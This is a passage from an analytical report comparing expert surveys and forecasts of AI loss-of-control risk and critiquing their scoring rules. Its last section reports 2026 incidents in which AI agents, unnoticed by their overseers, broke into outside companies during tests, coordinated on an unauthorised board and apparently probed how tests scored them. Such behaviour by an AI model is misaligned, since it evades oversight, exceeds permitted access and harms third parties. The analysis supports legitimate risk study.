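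Calling loss of human power an existential risk is plausible if the respondents were thinking of AI. People who can no longer direct or stop the systems that run their society may have no way to regain control, and their children would inherit the situation. The view is less plausible for animal rights, which a later parliament could repeal unless the animals' representatives had enough votes to prevent it.

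The scope grade is also firmer than the severity grade, because more than half of the answers support it, whereas as many respondents rejected "crushing" as chose it for severity. The survey had at most 92 participants, so even with a random sample of experts, a result of 50% would have been uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction. The sample was not random, because the Joint Research Centre sent the survey to experts, networks and organisations and used the replies it got.

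Another problem is that the rule combines two separate votes. Suppose 100 people answered both questions, with 53 choosing the widest scope and 50 choosing the worst severity, "crushing". Those votes add up to 103, so at least three people chose both, and at most 50 did. The share of respondents who themselves described an existential risk could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 50%. If the two answers were independent, it would be about 27%.

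For environmental degradation, the same calculation gives a range of 48% to 68%, so almost half of the panel, at the least, gave it both top grades. The share for loss of human power could be that high only if nearly everyone who thought it crushing also thought it permanent.

People who fear a risk on one scale usually fear it on the other too, so the true figure is probably well above 3%. The double meaning of the phrase could lower it, though. A respondent thinking of animal rights might consider the change permanent but bearable. Another might picture an AI disaster that kills many people before engineers shut the system down, which would be crushing but not permanent. Together they would supply both votes the rule requires, even though neither described an existential risk. The published results list scope and severity separately, so they don't show how often this happened.

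The Joint Research Centre also acknowledges a bias in its method, because it asked participants to focus on risks that people perceive as catastrophic or existential. It presents the study as a pilot and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

### An existential risk that seems to miss the rule

The Joint Research Centre also concludes that environmental disasters are an existential risk. It cites the numbers in the study's text, where 48% of respondents chose several generations and 25% chose all or almost all. Because several generations was the most frequent answer, the risk should have been classified as globally catastrophic.

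Combining the two widest scope levels would not explain why the study calls environmental disasters existential but poverty globally catastrophic. The two risks have almost the same distribution of scope ratings, with 73% of respondents choosing several generations or more for environmental disasters and 72% for poverty. The most frequent severity grade for both is "crushing".

A simpler explanation is that somebody swapped the two percentages when writing the text. With 48% for all generations and 25% for several, environmental disasters would meet the rule. The text contains other errors that make a swap plausible. According to the text, every risk received at least local scope, but the most frequent answer for both authoritarianism and psychological health issues was "personal". The three shares given for the severity of poverty add up to 103%, more than rounding can explain. The text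 isn't enough to determine whether the percentages or the label is wrong.

None of this changes the grade for loss of human power, because its stated figures fit the rule. If the error is in the label for environmental disasters, loss of human power would be one of only two risks in the top cell.

### Does it fit the definition?

The study's glossary defines an existential risk as one threatening the premature end of intelligent life that originated on Earth. The scoring rule is looser and can include risks that don't meet this definition. Under the rule, a harm can be "crushing" if it completely ruins people's lives, and it can ruin the lives of every later generation without killing them all.

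Animal rights appear to fall well short of an existential risk. The worst outcome the workshops linked to them was widespread malnutrition caused by limits on what people may eat. This could be a terrible famine, but it's hard to see why it would kill everyone, or why people with the power to change the law would go on starving. The Joint Research Centre also suggests that a loss of human power and representation could slow climate change and help ecosystems recover, and it calls such a recovery essential for human survival. This benefit makes it odd to class the loss as something that could end intelligent life.

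Loss of control over AI fits the glossary's definition better, though not in every form. If an AI system killed all humans, most people would call that an existential catastrophe, but the definition might not cover it, because an intelligent machine built on Earth might itself count as intelligent life that originated there. And if people survived in comfort under systems they could no longer direct, intelligent life would not have ended.

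The glossary leaves out the part of Bostrom's 2002 definition that would cover such a future. That part, quoted in the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024), includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. A future in which humans are safe and well fed but can never again choose their own direction could meet that condition. This is the best argument for counting a loss of human power as an existential risk.

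It helps the case of animal rights much less, and how much depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about human expansion might see permanent limits on land use as a drastic loss of potential, while someone who thinks animal suffering matters might expect a future better than the present. The survey had no question about which of these views respondents held.

The Commission's publicity made the risk sound more definite than the study does. In its 8 July 2024 announcement, the Joint Research Centre (2024) used "potentially existential" in the text but "existential" in the picture caption. Ten days later, an article on the Centre's EU Policy Lab site called the risk "the loss of human autonomy" and said the study evaluates "urgency", although the survey had no question about timing. By September, when the Centre took the study to the UN Summit of the Future, the EU Policy Lab (2024)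 was listing "the loss of human power" among existential threats.

The word "autonomy" changes the meaning as well as the tone. It suggests that people can no longer make their own choices, perhaps because software makes them instead. A reader who knew only this version would be unlikely to guess that the clearest way the study describes for the risk to arise involves giving animals the vote.

### Protecting nature at the expense of human power

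The Joint Research Centre returns to animal rights in the study's conclusions, describing a conflict between the existential risks it identified. Preventing environmental degradation and disasters would require better protection for animals and habitats. But if nature had rights, it would be much harder to grow food for an increasing population, build homes or travel. Humans might therefore have to accept a loss of power in return for a healthier environment. The Centre leaves the details to future research.

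A marsh cannot be both a nature reserve and a housing estate, so people who need homes may suffer if it is protected. But it is doubtful that they have lost power in a sense that could threaten humanity. A parliament that bans building on the marsh is exercising control over the land, and a later parliament can lift the ban. Most nature protection works like this and doesn't require giving nature a formal say in decisions.

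The argument is stronger if the rights are hard to withdraw. Courts might enforce a river's legal rights against an elected government, or representatives of other species might be able to veto new laws. People could then be unable to change course when they want to. But constitutions already restrict governments in similar ways to protect human rights, and few people regard this as a danger to human survival.

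If loss of power means loss of control over AI, the trade-off largely disappears, because protecting a forest doesn't hand any decisions to a machine. A government could put an AI system that no one could overrule in charge of all its protected land, but the danger would then come from the AI system's authority, not from protecting the forest.

The trade-off therefore depends on the animal-rights reading, while the existential grade is easier to defend on the AI reading. A ministry that accepted both without question could end up counting the fear of uncontrollable machines as a reason not to protect a marsh.

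## Where does it rank in other expert surveys?

Other expert surveys rank the risk anywhere from near the top to near the bottom. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks harm from AI 30th out of 33 risks over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) ranks "artificial intelligence runs wild" 6th out of 35 possible disruptions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks only with each other, and the two closest to loss of human control both rank outside the top five. None of these surveys used the label "loss of human control", so each ranking is for a somewhat different risk.

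### Thirtieth or fifth

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people, including officials, academics and business people, about risks for 2026, 2028 and 2036. For 2026, each respondent picked one top risk, and 4% picked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". That ranked it 8th, up from outside the top ten a year earlier. For the later years, the survey instead ranked risks by how severe respondents expected them to be, and AI came 30th for 2028 and 5th for 2036.

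AI ranks as one of the most pressing risks this year, almost the least severe by 2028 and near the top again by 2036. The change of question probably explains much of this, since it would be strange for the risk itself to swing so much. When everyone picks a single risk, the 4% of 1,300 respondents who put AI first, about 50 people, can lift it to 8th place whatever the other 1,250 think of it. A severity ranking also counts the views of those 1,250.

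The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons for 30th place: respondents may see harm from AI as still distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as misinformation and armed conflict. The first reason doesn't fit well with 8th place for the current year. The second is easier to believe, because the categories overlap. For example, the World Economic Forum describes an automated early-warning system that misreads a missile test and triggers a response from the other side's AI, starting a war through a technical error. That would be a sudden loss of control, but a respondent could just as well have scored it under "state-based armed conflict", which came 5th over two years.

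AI climbed 25 places between the two-year and the ten-year list, more than any other risk. But changes in rank don't measure changes in severity. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places, from 26th to 2nd, and no risk's severity score worsened more. A small part of AI's climb also came from other risks falling. Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures between countries, fell from 1st to 19th and was the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe. Armed conflict dropped out of the top ten.

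AI already ranked high in the 2025 edition, at 6th over ten years, and has since moved up one place. The discussion of AI has changed more than its rank. In 2024, the World Economic Forum focused on the concentration of the AI market, inequality between those who own the technology and those who don't, and the use of AI in war. The 2026 edition's chapter "AI at large" calls a loss of control to AI systems "the ultimate threat to societies".

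The chapter mostly describes a gradual loss of control. Even if AI improves only in small steps, AI agents, robots and automated infrastructure could take over one human function after another, reducing people's influence over the economy, culture and government. The World Economic Forum calls this a "creeping, structural shift of power" and thinks it could happen within the decade. It adds that companies increasingly use AI agents to develop better AI agents, which raises the risk that they stop understanding their own systems and gives regulators less time to catch up.

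All this takes up two paragraphs. The rest of the chapter covers unemployment, loneliness, fake videos, the water that data centres use, and AI in the armed forces. The key points at its start mention jobs, the loss of purpose and military escalation, but not control. Respondents gave one score to the whole category, so its 5th place doesn't show how they ranked loss of control. Someone who thinks machines will always obey, but expects them to put half the middle class out of work, would also have raised the category's rank.

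The ranking also depends on who answers. In a separate survey, the World Economic Forum asked business executives about risks to their own countries over two years. AI was among the top five in 20 countries and first in three of them. Its highest regional average rank was 4th, in South-Eastern Asia. The label and period were the same as in the survey that ranked AI 30th. An executive thinking about one country may have particular factories or call centres in mind, whereas someone asked about the world has to weigh AI against wars on other continents.

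### "Artificial intelligence runs wild"

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, compiled its 35 disruptions from published work, interviews and workshops. It wrote each one as a short scenario in the present tense, as if it had already happened. About 500 foresight experts, colleagues and other contacts, inside and outside the government, then rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated how many years away it was.

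Policy Horizons Canada's scenario is much milder than its label, which suggests a machine that nobody can stop. In the scenario, AI spreads quickly, "society cannot keep up", and most people don't understand where and how it is used. A country could fit this description even if every AI system in it did what its owner wanted. Policy Horizons Canada also mentions invasions of privacy, biased decisions, manipulated voters and heavy use of electricity and water. The closest it comes to sudden loss of control is AI that exploits weak points in critical infrastructure, but it is unclear whether the AI acts on its own or for a human attacker.

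The scenario describes a mostly passive loss of control, if it is one at all, in which people lose track of a technology without having to fight it. Parts of it were arguably already true at the time of the survey, which may have raised its likelihood score. But respondents who read only the title may have scored a more dramatic scenario, closer to a film plot.

The disruption ranked 10th on likelihood and outside the top ten on impact, but 6th when Policy Horizons Canada combined the two. It could rank higher on the combined list because only four disruptions were in the top ten on both scales: people being unable to tell what is true, the collapse of ecosystems, overwhelmed emergency services, and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Those took the first four places. The other disruptions on each list scored lower on the other scale. World war, for example, ranked first on impact but seemed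 so unlikely that it isn't in the combined top ten. AI scored fairly high on both scales, enough to rank above a collapse of the healthcare system, which was 3rd on impact.

The combined rank may also depend on how Policy Horizons Canada combined the likelihood and impact scores, which it doesn't specify. Suppose one disruption scores 5 on likelihood and 2 on impact, and another scores 3.4 on both. Adding the scores puts the first ahead, by 7 to 6.8. Multiplying them puts the second ahead, by 11.56 to 10. Multiplication favours disruptions with balanced scores, such as AI.

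Respondents expected AI to run wild in six years on average, so around 2030. They could choose anything from one year to more than ten, so the average could reflect broad agreement or a split between, for example, two years and ten. The expected date did not affect the ranking, whereas in the World Economic Forum's survey, someone who expects the harm in six years has to leave it out of the two-year answer. On average, the Canadian respondents expected none of the 35 disruptions within two years.

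Policy Horizons Canada also picked seven disruptions and asked which related ones would become more likely if each occurred. Six prominent disruptions were closely linked, including AI running wild, cyberattacks, the breakdown of democracy and "billionaires run the world". Policy Horizons Canada infers that all six are more probable than their separate scores suggest. This doesn't quite follow, because respondents may have already considered the links when they gave those scores.

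### Two risks among twenty-four

Both of these surveys treat AI as one risk among others, such as wars, epidemics and debts. Saeri and colleagues thought too few surveys had compared AI risks with one another. Their study, led by the FutureTech group at MIT, used a list of 24 AI risks that researchers had condensed from 1,725 entries in 74 earlier frameworks. Two of the 24 risks concern human control.

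The first is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which researchers usually call misalignment. It includes systems that deceive people, seek power or spread copies of themselves. The second is "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers people handing key decisions to AI, and AI making decisions that reduce people's control, until they feel powerless or can no longer think well for themselves. The two risks roughly correspond to active and passive loss of control.

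The study was a three-round Delphi survey conducted between September and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk.

MIT FutureTech asked the experts how likely each of five levels of harm was over the five years to 2030, and had them spread 100 points across the levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains the choice of period in a supplement: with three years, experts might have thought only of today's systems, while ten or fifteen would have made the answers much more uncertain. The levels have descriptions for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

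| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
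| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

MIT FutureTech told the experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by whichever kind reached the highest level. An outcome could therefore be "catastrophic" without killing anybody, and a financial crash that cost $100 billion would qualify. This is a much lower bar than "existential" in the Commission's study.

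The monetary scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The organisers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, partly because some AI-related harms, such as cybercrime, may already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the level below unchanged. Stix and colleagues estimated costs for twelve loss-of-control scenarios, and the mildest, at about $30 billion, falls in this gap.

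Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as now and take no further measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short and accept that experts probably imagined different policies.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these numbers, since the outcomes are likely to be correlated. For example, a single pandemic that terrorists had designed with the help of AI could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and careless competition between companies. Treating the 18 risks as independent would ignore this overlap and put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 85% or more.

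### Why misalignment missed the top five

The five most severe risks under business as usual were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The first three had the same score to two decimal places. All five scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so a risk outside the top five could have scored only 0.01 less than the fifth.

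Misalignment missed the top five even though the experts thought it quite likely to be catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues report that pragmatic mitigations would cut its chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points to 9%, so the chance under business as usual must have been about 17%. False information made the top five with a lower chance, 12.8%.

The reason is that, as MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the score is an average of the five levels of harm, weighted by the points that experts gave to each. In an invented example, experts give one risk 10 points for minor harm, 40 for substantial, 40 for severe and 10 for catastrophic, for a score of 3.5. They give a second risk 20 points for negligible harm, 10 for minor, 25 each for substantial and severe, and 20 for catastrophic. The second risk is twice as likely to end in catastrophe but scores only 3.15, because it is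 also more likely to do little harm.

Misalignment probably looks more like the second risk. The supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an AI-written summary of the experts' comments on misalignment, which participants saw in the final round alongside the comments themselves. Some experts doubted that today's kind of AI can have goals, and one attributed any harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Others thought misalignment unlikely but "rapidly catastrophic" if it happened. Another expected that by 2030 AI would complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours alone, and so be capable of sustained attacks on infrastructure. Averaging such different views produces a middling score that few of the experts would give.

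If Saeri and colleagues had ranked the same answers by the chance of catastrophe, misalignment would have moved ahead of false information and might have entered the top five. With mitigations in place, it would have overtaken competitive dynamics, which fell to 7%, but it would not have entered the top five because five other risks stayed above 10%.

Loss of human agency also came below the top five, and for this risk the severity scale is a more serious problem than the averaging, because none of its ten kinds of harm is a loss of control. People could gradually let AI systems choose their jobs, medical treatments and political opinions, and be content with the results, without anyone dying or losing money and without any law taking away a right or cancelling an election. An expert who thought this a disaster would struggle to find a level for it on the scale. Saeri and colleagues concede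 that security threats may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual changes in society. They left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts partly because the scale had no place for harm to an AI system, and similar caution seems reasonable for the ranking of loss of human agency.

The group scoring each risk also differed, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 125 rated misalignment, 127 rated loss of human agency, and just 34 rated environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. Ranking the risks by severity assumes that this extra worry is equal across the groups.

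One question avoids this problem, because all 272 experts saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, disinformation and influence, the loss of a shared reality, and dangerous capabilities. Neither of the risks about control made this top five either. The order did change further down, where overreliance on AI, which is similar to lost agency but milder, came 8th among the concerns and only 20th on severity. The experts may have been worried about something that the severity scale doesn't measure.

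### What moves the risk up and down

| Survey | Label | What it covers | Respondents | Period | Scoring rule | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | Harm from AI in general, from unemployment to loss of control | Over 1,300 | 2026 | Share naming it the top risk | 8th |
| World Economic Forum | As above | As above | Over 1,300 | Two years | Severity | 30th of 33 |
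| World Economic Forum | As above | As above | Over 1,300 | Ten years | Severity | 5th of 33 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Artificial intelligence runs wild | AI that spreads faster than society can understand it | About 500 | None fixed; expected in six years | Likelihood and impact combined | 6th of 35 |
| Policy Horizons Canada | As above | As above | About 500 | As above | Likelihood alone | 10th of 35 |
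| Policy Horizons Canada | As above | As above | About 500 | As above | Impact alone | Outside the top ten |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that work against people's aims, for example by deceiving them | 125 | Five years | Average severity | Outside the top five of 24 |
| Saeri and colleagues | Loss of human agency and autonomy | Key decisions passing to AI | 127 | Five years | Average severity | Outside the top five of 24 |

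The effect of the period is the clearest, because the World Economic Forum changed nothing else. The same people scored the same label against the same 32 other risks, and AI ranked 25 places higher when the period was eight years longer. Some of this rise is to be expected of a technology that is still improving, and some of it reflects the way short periods leave out harm that develops slowly.

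AI's rank in the Canadian survey depends on the scoring rule. It is 6th or 10th when likelihood counts, alone or with impact, but below 10th when only impact counts. The Commission's survey left likelihood out, yet loss of human power ended up in its top category. The obvious explanation for the difference is the label. "Loss of power by humans" describes a terrible result, whatever its cause, while "artificial intelligence runs wild", as Policy Horizons Canada defines it, describes a cause without specifying the result. People scoring impact will naturally rate the first higher.

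No survey has tested a broad label against a narrow one with the same respondents, but the MIT study shows how much the choice could affect a ranking. It has separate entries for "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which 22.1% of the experts chose as a top concern, and for the loss of a shared reality, which 21.6% chose. The World Economic Forum covers much of this in one category, "misinformation and disinformation". If Saeri and colleagues had merged their two entries, up to 43.7% of the experts would have chosen the result. Even with no change in the experts' views, the merged entry would have ranked first, above weapons and cyberattacks, unless nearly four in five of those who chose the second entry had also chosen the first.

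The MIT list splits loss of control in the same way. Besides misalignment and loss of agency, it includes dangerous capabilities, the risk ranked most severe. That entry covers AI systems that can deceive people or copy themselves, and Saeri and colleagues assign a harm to it if misuse, misalignment or accident could each cause it. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment could fit under either dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The top-ranked risk therefore already includes part of the danger that people lose control of AI.

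A broad label should generally score higher than a narrow one, because the chance that AI does some kind of serious harm can't be smaller than the chance that it does so by escaping human control. But respondents don't always reason this way. Someone who reads "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" may think of a chatbot that gives bad legal advice and score the whole category by that example. The category's low two-year ranking is consistent with many respondents having done this.

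The AI category's rank also depends on which other risks are listed. In the two general surveys, several other entries cover much of what people fear from AI. The top-ranked risk in the Canadian survey, "people cannot tell what is true and what is not", is partly about a flood of AI-generated content, and both surveys list cyberattacks separately. The AI category's rank then reflects only the concerns that respondents haven't already counted under other entries.

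Control by a few people is another rival risk, and both surveys that list it alongside a risk like loss of human control rank it higher. In Canada, "billionaires run the world" came 5th, one place above AI. In the MIT study, power centralisation was in the top five on severity and second among the experts' concerns, ahead of both misalignment and loss of agency. This lends some support to the objection that "human control" obscures whose control it is, since many experts seem more worried about the owners of AI than about AI that nobody controls. The World Economic Forum's ten-year list ranks AI 5th and the concentration of strategic resources and technologies 11th, but its AI category includes the inequality between owners and everyone else.

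The ranks in the last column of the table can't be compared directly. The 5th place in the World Economic Forum's survey is for severity over ten years, while the 6th place in the Canadian survey is for likelihood and impact at no fixed date. The two labels also have little in common beyond the word "intelligence", so the similar ranks don't necessarily show agreement. The MIT ranks aren't comparable with either, because every risk on that list is about AI. A risk ranked 20th out of 24 there might still have ranked above war or famine if the experts had been asked about them.

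Comparisons within a survey are safer, especially where only the period or the rule changes, but even these depend on who took part. Saeri and colleagues could track 826 of their invitations, and 163 of those invitees completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. People who volunteer for a long questionnaire about AI risks are probably more worried than their colleagues. That would raise the estimates of catastrophe more than it would change the order of the 24 risks, unless the volunteers were also especially concerned about particular risks.

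## How likely do experts think it is, and what have the events of 2026 changed?

AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity range from 0% to 100%, with a median of 10% in the newest large survey. The researchers answered in December 2024, before AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026. The break-in made some steps towards loss of control more believable. But OpenAI contained the agents, and the break-in did not settle the disagreement about the risk.

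The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives no probability for loss of control. It finds that expert opinion "varies greatly". Some experts think loss of control is implausible, and others think it likely enough to need attention, given how bad it could be. The report traces the disagreement to three conditions that would all have to hold. An AI system would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

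The capabilities that could help an AI escape human control include deceiving people, evading monitoring, carrying out long plans and spreading copies of itself. Some sceptics think AI will never have them, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. An AI can develop a harmful propensity without anyone meaning harm, because training can teach it the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Deployment matters because an agent with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

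Since all three conditions must hold, moderate disagreements about each one multiply. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming the others hold, gets an overall probability of 34%, while someone who gives each 20% gets 0.8%, about 43 times lower.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016. Its best-known question, which sets no deadline, is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

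AI Impacts ran its latest survey round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 researchers who published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

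The doubled median is weak evidence of a big change in opinion, because the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answer. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the 2024 round chose 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had chosen 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

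A researcher who puts the risk at 10% may still worry more about other risks. In the same survey, 83% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel a different question. The panel, which includes AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good forecasting record), estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

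Panel members estimated the risk under two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimates were 1% and 10%. The Institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times higher with rapid progress.

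A smaller poll, by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, came closest to asking about loss of control. It asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction before 2050, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

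| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | As above | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2050 | Median expert 1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | As above | 2050 | Median expert 5% |
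| Svenska Dagbladet, in Omni | Extinction, or comparable permanent loss of human control | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |

### How an older forecast has held up

Before these surveys, the usual reference was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts developed their forecasts in four stages from June to October. According to an AI-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Structured debate barely narrowed the gap between the groups.

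Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-term questions about AI progress have answers, and both experts and superforecasters underestimated that progress. According to the same summary, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to advances that have since happened, while superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, had given them only 9.7%.

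An AI-written summary is a weak basis for exact figures, and the comparison has a flaw even if the figures are right. It only counts advances that happened, so anybody who gave every advance a 90% chance would have scored best. A fair test would also include advances that forecasters expected but that didn't happen. The result still gives some reason to doubt the superforecasters' low extinction figure, insofar as they based it on slow progress in AI.

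The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked about different outcomes. If AI systems ran the world and kept everyone alive and comfortable, that would count as a catastrophe in the Nordic poll, provided the loss of control was severe and permanent, but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's question. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed 15% of humanity, that would count under the Institute's question even though people had never lost control of any machine. The Institute's panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, and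 the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Purely financial disasters also counted as catastrophic in the MIT study.

The wording of a survey question can affect the answers even when the outcome it asks about stays the same. A critic in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction.

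People have never permanently lost control of a technology to the technology itself, so experts have no past cases from which to calculate the odds. An insurer, by comparison, can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview, as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

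Researchers can measure steps that would have to precede a loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests tracking abilities such as self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and how often AI systems use them. These measurements make the risk more concrete, but estimating its probability from them still requires a theory of how the steps lead to a lasting loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives no likelihood estimates.

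Surveying AI models doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers put the extinction question to 241 language models and got a headline estimate of 10%. Models are trained on what people write, so their agreement with AI Impacts' respondents is hardly independent evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios show how heavily the estimates depend on what people expect AI to be able to do. Suppose someone accepts the panel's medians for 2100 and, for simplicity, ignores the possibility of progress between slow and rapid. Their overall estimate of an AI catastrophe is 4% if they give rapid progress a 25% chance, and 8% if they give it a 75% chance. The estimate doubles without any change in how dangerous they think a particular AI system would be.

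Forecasts of AI progress vary between surveys and with the wording of the question. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In the 2024 round, the 50% date was 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be automated, which sounds like nearly the same question, the 50% date was 2098.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), past forecasters tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were asked, though the data are limited. The 2016 respondents were an exception, with a forecast of 45 years. The 2024 respondents' shorter forecast of 18 years is back within the usual range, so it could reflect real progress or the same tendency.

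The choice of respondents can affect the results more than any of this. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the talks began. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median in 2023. Like the volunteers in the MIT study, they were probably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

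AI Impacts tried harder to avoid this. According to its *FAQ*, staff wrote to every author they could reach, didn't reveal the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. Nine in ten of those invited for the 2024 round still didn't answer. AI Impacts also thinks staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

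Their absence may lower the median. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively. Company researchers may know more about the newest systems, but people who expect AI to transform the world also have more reason to join an AI company.

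### The break-ins of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, the researchers running the test had not known about the break-in. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them and later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

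METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

On 30 July, Anthropic, another AI company, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach was in April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

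In February, the Safety Report concluded that AI systems showed the relevant capabilities only in rudimentary form, in certain laboratory settings, and that they usually failed or got caught. That judgement looks dated after July, when hundreds of agents coordinated against a real company and the people responsible for them noticed too late to prevent it.

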